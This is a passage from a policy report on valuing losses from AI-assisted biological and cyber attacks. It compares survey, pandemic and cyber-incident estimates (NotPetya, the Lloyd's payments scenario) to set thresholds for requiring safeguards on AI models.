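In the earlier example, an attack costing $5 trillion was equivalent to 500,000 deaths, and the designation threshold was 2%. If the loss is entirely deaths, an exponent of 1.2 lowers the threshold to about 0.14%, while 0.84 raises it to about 16%. Small differences in the exponent matter this much because the formula extrapolates a pattern from ordinary accidents to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

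The result also depends on what counts as one event. With a = 1.2, a single pandemic that kills 1 million people has a multiplier of 15.8. If an analyst treats the same deaths as 1,000 local outbreaks with 1,000 deaths each, the multiplier is 4.0.

Some safety rules build in much stronger aversion to many deaths at once. Under the Dutch criterion for nuclear plants, the allowed probability of an accident falls with the square of the death toll, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A rule without this aversion would require it to be only ten times less likely.

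The Dutch criterion limits how often accidents may happen and does not set what society should pay to prevent one. If it were used as a price, with a = 2, an accident that killed 10,000 people would weigh as much as 100 million separate deaths and cost $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. Rheinberger and Treich's main criticism of such limits is that they lack a sound theoretical basis. The criterion shows that a government has chosen to be catastrophe averse, but not that the public wants it to be or that 2 is the right exponent.

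### What people choose in surveys

In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25–30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate Underground accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were. When they had to choose how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents. People wanted to pay substantially more for safety on the Underground than on the roads, but Jones-Lee and Loomes attribute all of this difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility rather than to the possibility of a large accident.

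Most other surveys also find that people accept the more catastrophic option. Of the 19 results in Rheinberger and Treich's table, 13 show this, three show aversion and three are mixed. In a 1984 study by Slovic and colleagues, more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce the number of accidents that kill one person than the number that kill 300. A Swedish traffic study by Carlsson and colleagues (2012) found a similar preference among the public. Public administrators were split, with about 40% on each side and 20% indifferent.

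Some studies do find an aversion to many deaths at once, but their results are hard to generalise. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, tested Keeney's conflict by asking whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others or let all 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. Of 118 people, 100 approved the sacrifice, but when Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the shared risk. Hubert and colleagues (1991) found strong aversion among French administrators, but they interviewed only 22, all responsible for local safety. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found aversion to nuclear accidents that could kill thousands, but dread of nuclear power may explain part of the result.

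Wording can reverse people's answers to these surveys. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two options. In one, 400 people would certainly die. The other gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When they were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. Druckman (2001) included both deaths and lives saved in each option, and 43% chose the certain outcome.

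The choices in these surveys also differ greatly from the decision an AI company faces. Participants make hypothetical choices as if they were a government, and usually ignore what their choice would cost. Some participants in Rheinberger's study explained that they would hold the authorities responsible for many small accidents but regarded a rare large one as chance. An attack that used an AI model released without safeguards would not look like chance, so people might judge it more harshly.

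Most of the surveys describe fewer than 1,000 deaths. Fischhoff (1983) went up to 100,000, and at least 70% of participants chose the gamble in every version. Sunstein's example, with 200 million deaths, is the only entry in the table at pandemic scale. Rheinberger and Treich list it as evidence that people accept catastrophes, but they describe it as a thought experiment and give no sample. Indifference to scale also doesn't show that large disasters matter less. People find it hard to feel the difference between 10,000 deaths and 100,000, and a policy based on that reaction would undervalue most of the victims.

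### Deliberate and dreaded causes

The evidence for a premium is better when surveys ask about the cause of death. In 2009, the economist W. Kip Viscusi surveyed a nationally representative American sample. Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities* reports that respondents valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster, but about as highly as preventing one from a traffic accident.

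The size of the premium therefore depends on the comparison. Most official VSLs come from risks at work, which are closer to traffic accidents than to earthquakes in how often people face them, so Viscusi's result gives little reason to raise the VSL. But traffic accidents pose a greater risk to the respondents themselves, which may have raised the value they placed on preventing traffic deaths for reasons other than the cause of death.

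Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, reach a higher figure. They start from a value of a statistical life (VSL) that then averaged about $6.5 million. Many VSL estimates are based on workplace risks, and people may find terrorism more dreaded and ambiguous than those risks, and less voluntary or controllable. Robinson and colleagues conclude that these differences could raise the value, "possibly doubling" it. The doubling is a judgement about how far evidence from other risks applies to terrorism.

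An AI-assisted biological attack would share all of those features, so a factor between 1 and 2 is a reasonable range for deaths from deliberate attacks. Unlike an exponent above 1, this factor does not grow with the number of victims. Even when deaths make up the whole loss, it at most halves the designation threshold. An analyst who uses it should not also add a premium for scale to reflect the same fears, because people asked about terrorism may already have mass deaths in mind. The surveys give no sound basis for any exponent other than 1, and a regulator that uses a different one should present it as a policy choice.

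## Historical records and economic accounts of pandemic losses

The loss from a biological attack depends on how many people it kills, the monetary value assigned to each death, and what other damage it does. No terrorist has yet started a large epidemic, so analysts use natural epidemics to estimate the deaths and other damage.

### Three estimates of size and frequency

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected records of 476 epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths a year per thousand people in the world while it lasted. To estimate how common intense epidemics are relative to milder ones, they used 182 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 with known deaths and durations. They left out later ones because vaccines and effective treatments had changed how epidemics end. They assumed that the mix of intensities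 is still the same today, and used the number of epidemics between 2000 and 2019 to estimate how often new ones start.

By this method, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs once in 877 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 once in 129 years. Marani and colleagues originally gave 400 and 59 years, but they found an error in their code and published a correction in March 2023. The original 95% confidence interval for the 1918 figure was 332 to 489 years, far below the corrected value. The interval was narrow because it allowed only for errors in the historical records, which the team simulated by changing each recorded intensity by up to 50%. It did not cover errors in the calculation or the possibility that the mix of epidemic sizes has changed since 1945.

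In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) studied only influenza. Six influenza pandemics since the 1700s each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, or 2 million to 6 million people at the 2017 population. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1%. For severe pandemics, they relied on models built for the insurance industry. In these models, a pandemic like that of 1918 occurs once in 100 to 200 years and would kill 21 million to 33 million people today. Fan and colleagues estimate 720,000 expected deaths a year, about 95% of them from severe pandemics.

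*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) uses the corrected curve by Marani and colleagues but caps it at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year. This matches the highest published estimate for the 1918 pandemic, 100 million deaths over three years. The paper adds economic losses to mortality losses. It does not report expected deaths, but its mortality losses imply about 240,000 a year.

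| | Marani and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Glennerster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | All | Influenza | All |
| Main data | 182 epidemics, 1600–1945 | Influenza since the 1700s, insurance models | Marani's corrected curve, with a cap |
| Years between pandemics like 1918 | 877 | 100–200 | About 790, from their formula |
| Expected deaths a year | Not given | 720,000 | About 240,000 |
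| Expected loss a year | Not given | $500 billion | $712 billion |

Fan and colleagues count only one disease but still estimate three times as many deaths. Glennerster and colleagues think earlier studies gave too little weight to medical progress by drawing on longer periods. They may be right, but the recent record is too short to establish how often a pandemic like that of 1918 should occur. According to *Global health 2050*, at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks occurred between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. Madhav and colleagues tried to compensate for the shortage of large events by simulating tens of thousands of possible pandemics, but simulations still require assumptions about how often outbreaks start and how they spread.

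### Deaths per year and deaths per event

"Deaths per year" means two different things in these studies. The 720,000 is an average over all years, most of which have no pandemic, so it already includes the low probability of one. Intensity is the number of deaths in a year when an epidemic is under way. The averted harm, H, must instead be based on the total number of deaths in one event, which the formula then multiplies by the rise in the probability of an attack.

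An analyst who used 720,000 in the formula as the death toll of a severe attack would count the rarity of pandemics twice. The result would be too low by a factor of 30 to 45, compared with one based on the 21 million to 33 million deaths in a pandemic like that of 1918.

Confusing a pandemic's intensity (deaths per year relative to population) with its total deaths is a less serious mistake, but an easier one to make. Marani and colleagues put COVID-19 at 2.5 million deaths a year, based on about 3.5 million reported deaths in the first 72 weeks. Glennerster and colleagues list 21.3 million deaths over three years, including deaths that were not reported as COVID-19. Yet they list an intensity of 0.32 deaths per thousand people a year, which corresponds to a total of only about 7.5 million. With 21.3 million deaths, the intensity would be 0.91, and by their formula a pandemic that intense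 would occur about once every 220 years, not every 105 as they report. The death toll is also uncertain, since their introduction cites a range of 7 million to 13 million.

### From deaths to dollars

Both economic studies multiply expected deaths by a value of a statistical life (VSL) and add other losses. Glennerster and colleagues use a world average VSL of $1.3 million, from a 2022 study that estimates the US value at $7.2 million. Fan and colleagues vary the VSL with income, and only 28,000 of their 720,000 expected deaths a year are in high-income countries. Their total is about $690,000 per death, including lost income. At the US health department's central value of $14.1 million, the same deaths would cost $10.2 trillion a year, about 20 times their estimate.

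Glennerster and colleagues reach a higher dollar total despite fewer deaths, partly because of their VSL and partly because of economic growth. They assume that the VSL and output grow by 1.6% a year, discount future losses at 4%, and convert the total into a constant yearly amount. This multiplies the first-year loss of about $427 billion by 4 / (4 − 1.6) = 1.67. With a discount rate of 2%, the multiplier is 5 and the yearly loss rises to $2.1 trillion, the highest figure in their sensitivity tests. Distant growth has little bearing on a safeguard that protects people for only a few years, so the first-year figure is a better comparison for it.

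Deaths make up 73% of their total, lost output 16% and lost schooling 11%. They estimate lost output from five epidemics: the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. In the curve they fit, a tenfold increase in deaths corresponds to about 2.9 times as much lost output. The curve fits well statistically, but three of its five points are outbreaks with fewer than 12,000 deaths. Of the two large pandemics, the deadlier one caused the smaller loss of output. On their figures, the 1918 influenza killed about 1.7% of the world's population and cost 6% of a year's output, while COVID-19 killed about 0.3% and cost 14.4%.

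### What is in the $16 trillion estimate

In October 2020, Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* what COVID-19 would cost the United States, assuming that the country would largely contain it by the autumn of 2021. The paper's appendix gives the calculation for each part of the estimate.

| Part | Cost | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | Gap between official forecasts made in January and July 2020, for the years to 2030 |
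| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | 625,000 deaths × $7 million |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | About 1.05 million people × 35% of $7 million |
| Mental health | $1.6 trillion | 79 million people × 20% of a year × $100,000 |

Almost two-thirds of the lost output was a forecast for 2022 to 2030. The lost output was also in 2012 dollars, while the health losses were not, so the two should not strictly be added together. The comparison that put the total at 90% of annual US GDP also used 2012 dollars, and the share would be smaller in 2020 dollars.

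Cutler and Summers also forecast the number of deaths. They began with about 190,000 recorded deaths, assumed that 5,000 more people would die each week for a year, and added 40% for deaths not attributed to the virus. By mid-2022, the United States had recorded more than 1 million COVID-19 deaths. Valued at $7 million each, 1 million deaths would come to $7 trillion, close to the forecast loss of output.

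The estimate for lasting illness is much weaker. Nobody had long-term data on COVID-19 in 2020, so Cutler and Summers based the share of patients with lasting complications on SARS and the loss in quality of life on chronic lung disease. They assumed that the complications would last for life.

The two illness estimates also use different prices for a year of health. The mental health estimate uses $100,000, and at that price a life valued at $7 million would have to contain 70 healthy years. Most survivors of severe COVID-19 were middle-aged or older. If they had 25 years left on average, pricing each year at $100,000 would lower the cost of lasting illness to about $0.9 trillion. Spreading the $7 million over those 25 years would instead give a price of $280,000 a year. Using that price in both estimates would leave the cost of lasting illness at $2.6 trillion and raise the mental health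 cost to $4.4 trillion. The data behind the estimates give no reason to prefer either change.

Another problem with the mental health figure is that it compares results from two different surveys. The share of adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression rose from 11.0% in the first to 40.9% in the second, and some of that rise may reflect the change of survey.

Adding up the COVID-19 figures that Glennerster and colleagues use gives a later account for the whole world. At $1.3 million each, 21.3 million deaths cost $27.7 trillion. Lost output adds $13.8 trillion, and the lower earnings of children whose schools closed add $10 trillion, for a total of $51.5 trillion. Deaths are 54% of this total, compared with 27% in the US account, even though the VSL is less than a fifth as high. The US account has much more lost output per death, partly because American output per person is higher, and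 partly because Cutler and Summers included a decade of forecast losses and undercounted deaths.

### Two ways to count the same loss twice

Pandemics reduce output largely because people stay at home and businesses close, which prevents deaths by reducing infections. Fan and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that efforts to avoid infection would cause about 60% of the fall in output in a pandemic like that of 1918. These efforts also help explain why COVID-19 reduced output more than the 1918 influenza did, even though it killed a much smaller share of people.

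Adding lost output to deaths is correct when both figures describe the same pandemic, because people suffered both losses. It is a mistake to add the output lost in a pandemic that people fought to the deaths expected if they had not fought it. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which uncontrolled spread of COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. Adding the output actually lost to that higher toll would count both the cost of the precautions and the deaths they prevented.

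The second overlap is between the VSL and lost earnings. The amount people would pay to stay alive reflects everything they expect to enjoy, including what they would buy with their future earnings. If the lost output includes what the victims would have produced, adding it to the VSL counts most of those earnings twice. The taxes they would have paid are a separate loss, because other people would have benefited from them.

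For COVID-19, this overlap is small. US output in 2020 was about $54,000 per person in 2012 dollars, the unit of the lost-output estimate, so 625,000 average people would have produced around $34 billion a year, or $340 billion over ten years. That is less than 5% of the lost output estimated by Cutler and Summers, and it is too high because most victims were past working age. The overlap could be much larger for an attack that killed a tenth of a country's workers, because the loss of those workers could account for much of the fall in output.

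Glennerster and colleagues tried to avoid counting the same losses twice. When a study of economic losses already included the value of lives lost, they removed that value before adding their own estimate. They also left long-term wage losses out of lost output because they counted the effect of missed schooling separately.

### Loss per death under two accounting choices

The total can include every loss in the account, or it can leave out lost output and lost schooling on the view that these losses come mainly from measures to prevent further deaths.

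| Account of COVID-19 | Everything added | Output and schooling left out |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Cutler and Summers | $25.8 million per death | $13.6 million per death |
| World, from Glennerster and colleagues' figures | $2.4 million per death | $1.3 million per death |

In both accounts, the first choice gives a loss about 1.9 times the second. If the loss per attack were based entirely on one of these figures, the designation threshold would differ by the same factor depending on which was used.

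Adding everything is the better choice for H, because a safeguard that prevents an attack prevents both the deaths and the closures. This method requires a death toll that accounts for the precautions people would take. If the only available toll assumes no precautions, the second choice is safer.

Neither figure is a reliable multiplier for a much deadlier epidemic. Lost output in the world account is about $650,000 per death. If deaths rose tenfold and output losses followed the curve that Glennerster and colleagues fitted, the loss per death would fall to about $190,000. A society that stopped functioning could lose far more than that, but none of the five epidemics used to fit the curve came close to causing such a collapse.

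### Natural pandemics as a proxy for deliberate ones

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses natural epidemics to estimate the death toll of a deliberate one. The estimate covers only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, and a separate part of the model covers how likely an attack is to reach that size. This division is sensible because the historical record gives some indication of how large an epidemic might become, but the 877-year interval between pandemics like 1918 is no guide to how often someone will try to cause one.

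Righetti gives reasons why deliberate epidemics could be either smaller or larger than natural ones. They could be smaller because attackers might use whatever is easiest to make instead of what is most severe. They could be larger because attackers are trying to kill people, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely. The second argument is weaker here because the minimum of 10,000 deaths already excludes the mildest outcomes.

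Marani and colleagues chose epidemics from before 1945, so a similar disease might kill fewer people under a modern health system. But their method also assumes that future epidemics will have the same mix of sizes as past ones, which could be wrong if someone selects or alters a disease. Forecasters in a survey that Righetti used, especially the biosecurity specialists, thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much less likely than the historical curve implies. Their judgement is relevant, but nobody can check it against a deliberate epidemic. The natural record is therefore a reasonable guide to the middle of the range but a poor guide to its upper end.

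To reach a central figure, Righetti first compared the same three lines of research. Marani and colleagues estimate that the average epidemic kills 2.2 million people a year, and Glennerster and colleagues estimate 1.5 million. Righetti assumed that an epidemic lasts two years, which gives 4.4 million and 3 million deaths per event. An earlier study by Fan and colleagues gives a higher figure, about 20 million, because it covers only influenza pandemics. Without that study, most of the averages lie between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowers this range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

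Righetti settled on 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 0.1 million to 10 million. The survey gave similar answers, but its participants had seen the historical estimates, so Righetti treats it as a check rather than independent evidence. The central figure is a judgement about the average toll, not the most likely one. If the range marks the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which is skewed, then half of such epidemics kill fewer than 1 million people and the average is about 2.7 million.

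Righetti describes the lower end of the range, 100,000 deaths, as Ebola, but the West African epidemic of 2013–2016 killed about 11,300 people. Using 11,300 as the 5th percentile changes the lognormal average little, to about 2.8 million, because the wider range also makes very large epidemics more likely. For a scenario in which AI also helps attackers find new viruses, Righetti raises the central figure to 10 million and the upper end to 100 million.

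At the $8.75 million VSL that Righetti uses, 2.5 million deaths cost about $22 trillion, and at the $1.3 million world average, they cost $3.3 trillion. The invented loss of $5 trillion per attack, which gave a threshold of 2%, lies between the two. Replacing it with these figures gives thresholds of about 0.5% and 3%. The range for the number of deaths is much wider, spanning a factor of 100, and more research on the VSL would not narrow it.

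## Incident records and scenario models of cyberattack losses

The estimated cost of a biological attack depends mainly on how many people it would kill. For cyberattacks, most of the estimated loss comes from interrupted business, and analysts have real attacks to study. Published estimates for a single incident can still differ by a factor of ten or more, and the best-known hypothetical attack would cost hundreds of times as much as any attack of the past decade.

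### What each kind of source leaves out

| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Company surveys | Costs that firms report, often as an average per stolen record | Firms that do not answer; differences between breaches |
| Insurance claims | Losses that policies cover | Uninsured victims and excluded losses |
| Company disclosures | Costs that listed firms report to investors | Private firms, public bodies, most effects on customers |
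| Scenario models | Lost output in an attack that has not happened | Deaths; evidence that an attack would unfold that way |

Multiplying the number of stolen records by an average cost per record can greatly overstate losses. In 2023, criminals stole data from organisations that used MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Estimates of $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion for the total loss use IBM's average of $165 per record. In *Rewriting History*, the reinsurance broker and researcher Tom Johansmeyer (2026) points out that this method gives Wilton Re, a fairly small reinsurer, a loss of $198 million, or nearly 80% of its yearly life and health premiums. The insurers he interviewed all thought the whole event had cost less than $1 billion. They mostly see their own clients' losses, so their figure could be too low, but it is more believable than Wilton Re losing that much without anyone noticing.

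Insurance records cover only part of the economy. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) puts all cyber premiums in 2022 at about $9.2 billion. Economic losses already include insured losses, so adding the two together would count the insured losses twice.

### Where NotPetya's $10 billion comes from

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that spread through Ukrainian tax software and then through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but its makers kept no record of the decryption keys, so victims could not recover their files by paying.

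The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion, which Johansmeyer attributes to the White House, citing a 2018 article in *Wired*. The White House's public statement, quoted in Insurance Journal (2018), mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage" and gave no method. Johansmeyer has confidence in the figure because three of the five estimates he found lie between $8 billion and $10 billion. He discards the other two, $3 billion and $57 billion, which come from a single RAND study. But the $8 billion estimate is his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop, and the average he reports implies that the other two in that range are both $10 billion, so they may well be the same estimate repeated.

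In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer traces $4.9 billion of losses from NotPetya to particular victims. His total includes $1.7 billion for the drug company Merck, from insurance data, and $1 billion for FedEx. The companies themselves disclosed $670 million and $400 million, and using those figures would reduce the total to about $3.2 billion. Johansmeyer also assumes that victims without a published figure lost very little. If that is right, NotPetya cost about $5 billion, half the $10 billion figure.

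Sources also differ on Ukraine's share. Johansmeyer puts it at no more than $560 million, but Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET as placing 80% of the damage there. ESET was probably counting infected computers, since Johansmeyer cites a similar ESET figure, 75%, as a share of infections.

The most careful study, *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), also estimates losses among the direct victims' customers. It adds up the losses disclosed by eight listed companies, which total $1.8 billion, then compares 233 of their customers with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The customers' yearly profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the other firms. The paper conservatively puts their total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the direct victims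 reported. It finds no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

The percentage is more reliable than the dollar figure. A loss of $7.3 billion is about $31 million per customer, or 1.3% of $2.4 billion in assets. But the affected customers had average assets of about $42 billion. If each had lost 1.3%, the total would be nearly $130 billion, which is implausible, so the biggest customers probably lost a much smaller share. The dollar figure also changed between versions of the study. It is $7.3 billion in the 2021 revision, but Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reported twice as much from the original.

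The $1.8 billion and $7.3 billion add up to $9.1 billion, which is probably close to the White House figure only by coincidence, because the study left out Ukrainian and Russian firms, private companies, government agencies and hospitals. NotPetya cost billions of dollars, but the evidence does not show whether it cost $5 billion, $10 billion or considerably more.

### The CrowdStrike outage and the Jaguar Land Rover attack

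In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. It was an accident, but it gives some idea of how far a failure in widely used software can spread. Two firms that model cyber risk estimated the loss. Parametrix put it at $5.4 billion, while Cyence put it at $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. Parametrix studied the Fortune 500 and Cyence's explanation concentrates on airlines, so the two estimates may not cover the same victims.

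In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer prefers the lower estimate. He objects that Parametrix's $5.4 billion would make the outage costlier than WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware attack in 2017, but this objection is weak because it assumes WannaCry was worse. His argument from insurance is better. Most estimates of the insured loss fall between $300 million and $1.5 billion. If insurance covers 10% of losses, an insured loss of $500 million implies a total of $5 billion, close to Parametrix's figure, but insurers told him that the total was not far above what they had covered. The choice between the two estimates therefore rests largely on private conversations.

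The outage is also a poor guide to how long a deliberate attack would last, because CrowdStrike wanted its customers' computers working again, unlike NotPetya's makers, who wanted to keep their victims' computers unusable.

Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, suffered a cyberattack in late August 2025 that halted its UK production for about five weeks. The company's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) confirms that the halt would last until at least 1 October but gives no cost. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grades British incidents, estimates that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), and Wells (2025) gives the Centre's modelled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The estimate includes lost business, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers. According to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to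 cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*, the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. *Jaguar Land Rover hack cost £1.9bn* (Reeves, 2025) mistakenly describes the economy-wide estimate as a cost to the carmaker.

JLR's own losses during the halt account for less than a third of the estimate. Red Hot Cyber's *$2.5 billion* (2025) puts them at £108 million a week in fixed costs and lost profits, or £540 million over five weeks. The rest must come from the slow restart, the repairs and other firms' losses. Much of that was still a forecast when the Centre published its figure in October, because full recovery was not expected until January 2026, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*.

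### Stolen money, delayed sales and deaths

Money stolen in a cyberattack is a transfer to the extent that the criminals keep it. The social loss is what people use up because of the crime. Suppose criminals steal and keep $100 million after spending $20 million worth of time and equipment on the attack, and their victims spend $30 million on repairs. The victims are $130 million worse off, but society has lost $50 million. A ransom is also a transfer, though it may fund the next attack.

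An analyst can reasonably choose not to subtract a thief's gain from the victims' losses, in which case the loss in this example is the full $130 million. The analyst should state this choice, because many published totals mix theft with disruption. The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, a category that includes business disruption as well as the theft of intellectual property and other confidential information. If a foreign competitor steals a trade secret, a national account records a loss, but a worldwide account treats part of that loss as a transfer to the competitor.

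Disruption moves money between firms as well. Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya made customers more likely to drop the suppliers it had shut down and to start buying from others. Rivals therefore gained part of what those suppliers lost. Such gains can make a comparison between affected and unaffected firms overstate the total loss. If an affected firm loses $10 million and a rival in the comparison group gains $4 million, the comparison shows a loss of $14 million, although the two firms together lost $6 million.

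Other sales are only delayed. The NotPetya study lists a $43 million loss for the skincare company Beiersdorf, one of its eight firms. Beiersdorf reported that €35 million of sales (roughly $40 million) had moved from one quarter to the next, so most of the listed loss may be revenue it later collected.

The usual figures overstate losses by counting transfers and delays, but they also leave out the value of lives lost, which appears in neither company accounts nor GDP. A cyberattack can cause deaths if a hospital loses access to its records and treats patients late, or if a long power cut stops heating and medical equipment. To include these deaths, an analyst would multiply the number of deaths above normal during the disruption by the value of a statistical life (VSL).

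Suppose an attack disrupts the care of 1 million hospital patients and raises their death rate from 2% to 2.2%. At the US health department's central value of $14.1 million per death, the 2,000 extra deaths cost $28 billion, nearly three times the usual estimate for NotPetya. About 710 deaths would match that estimate. A rise this small would be hard to detect in any single hospital, so the lack of a death count after an attack is only weak evidence that nobody died.

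### The assumptions behind a $3.5 trillion attack

In October 2023, the London insurance market Lloyd's (2023) published a scenario in which hackers disrupt a major payments system. Working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, it estimated that the world would lose $3.5 trillion of output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan.

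The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* puts the probability of such an attack at about 3.3%, or once in 30 years. If that is a yearly probability, this scenario alone has an expected cost of about $117 billion a year. Losses from actual cyber catastrophes since 1998 have averaged about $13 billion a year, according to Johansmeyer's figures.

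The disruption also has to spread very widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* reports that the model covers 107 countries and three levels of severity. The mildest would cost $2.2 trillion, 30 times the largest loss on Johansmeyer's list.

The American Academy of Actuaries warns that published cyber scenarios are hard to compare because their methods and coverage differ. It proposes a standard framework based on an input-output model, which traces how trouble in one industry reaches the next. In its simplest form, the model is

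x = Ax + c,

where c is the share of each industry's output that the attack stops directly, A says how strongly each industry depends on the others, and x is the total share each industry loses. Suppose an attack stops 20% of payment services. If shops lose half a percentage point of output for each point that payments lose, their output falls by 10%. If transport firms lose 0.3 points for each point that shops lose, theirs falls by 3%. A fuller version of the model adds how quickly each industry recovers.

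Models with fixed dependencies like these assume that nobody can switch to another supplier. After NotPetya, profits did not fall at customers with at least five suppliers in the affected industry, and the damage did not spread to the customers' own customers. A model with fixed dependencies would have overstated those losses, but it might do better for an attack on a payment system, because there may be no other system to switch to.

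The duration needed for a $3.5 trillion loss is harder to believe. World output is about $105 trillion a year, so the loss equals 12 days of output, or a 10% fall lasting four months. NotPetya stopped work at many of its direct victims for three to four weeks. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days and meanwhile handled about 80% of its normal volume by hand. To reach $3.5 trillion, a payments attack would have to last much longer than NotPetya's disruption or do economic damage that continued after the computers were working again.

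The estimate also depends on how much output is lost permanently. People who cannot pay for a refrigerator this week may buy it next month, but restaurants will not make up every missed meal. If 40% of the lost output returned later and the model had not allowed for it, the true loss would be $2.1 trillion. After NotPetya, affected customers used cash and bank credit to maintain investment and employment, which gives some reason to expect a quick recovery. But an attack on the payments system might cut off that cash and credit just when firms needed them.

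### Whether cyber catastrophes are manageable

Johansmeyer thinks fears of an economic cataclysm from cyberattacks are badly exaggerated. He counts an event as a cyber catastrophe if it has many victims and costs at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. "Catastrophe" is an insurance term and does not imply a national disaster. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) notes that the United States has about 70 property catastrophes a year, most of them minor.

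He finds 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, with a combined cost of about $356 billion after inflation. Natural disasters cost almost as much, $320 billion, in 2024 alone. No cyber event since 2009 has reached the list's average of $14.8 billion. The four in 2023 and 2024 cost $5.3 billion together in his table, though he puts them at $8 billion to $10 billion in War on the Rocks. Even the higher estimate is less than the cost of one bad hurricane. He argues that the true figures are probably lower still, because publicity tends to exaggerate losses. He concludes that economies can absorb such attacks and that governments should put more effort into fast recovery. He gives little weight to scenarios like Lloyd's because they extrapolate too far from limited data.

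He is persuasive about the size of past losses, but less so about their decline. More than half of his total comes from three computer worms, SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, which spread between 2001 and 2004. He chose their figures largely because they agreed with estimates by Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. If Mi2g exaggerated, the early losses were smaller than he estimates, and losses have fallen much less since then.

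The definition also excludes attacks on a single victim, which is presumably why the list omits the JLR attack, even though it cost more than any listed event after 2017. It excludes everyday crime too. The list has no events for 2016, a year in which the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the US lost at least $57 billion.

A more basic problem is that 27 years is a short time to look for rare events. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for judging future risks by past experience alone. If an attack on the scale of Lloyd's scenario had a 1-in-30 chance of happening each year, there would be a 40% chance of seeing none in 27 years. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only yearly probabilities above about 10%, and even that assumes that attackers, defences and dependence on computers have not changed since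 1998. If losses are fat-tailed, most of the average loss comes from rare events like those missing from the record.

The record is too short to confirm or refute Lloyd's estimate of a 1-in-30 chance, and the scenario's loss is nearly 50 times the largest on Johansmeyer's list. Both sides also have a commercial interest, since Lloyd's is a market for cyber insurance and Johansmeyer works in reinsurance and wants more capital to flow into it.

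The disagreement matters greatly for designation. In the invented example at the start, where safeguards cost $2 billion and the rise is 1 percentage point a year, the averted harm is 2% of the loss per attack. The table applies this percentage to four losses. One comes from an earlier Lloyd's scenario about cloud services, for which Fortune (2017) gives an upper figure of $121 billion.

| Loss per attack | Averted harm (H) | Designation threshold (p*) |
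|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, $10 billion | $0.2 billion | Designation never pays |
| SoBig, $73 billion | $1.5 billion | Designation never pays |
| Lloyd's cloud scenario, $121 billion | $2.4 billion | 82% |
| Lloyd's payments scenario, $3.5 trillion | $70 billion | 2.9% |

With a rise of only 1 percentage point, no attack on Johansmeyer's list would justify the safeguards. But AI might make moderate attacks much more frequent. If a model led to one extra NotPetya every two years, the averted harm would be $10 billion and the threshold 20%. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, allow for this by estimating the number of attackers and attempts as well as the damage from each success. A developer who accepts Johansmeyer's view of catastrophes could therefore still have good reason to designate a model that made moderate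 attacks common enough.

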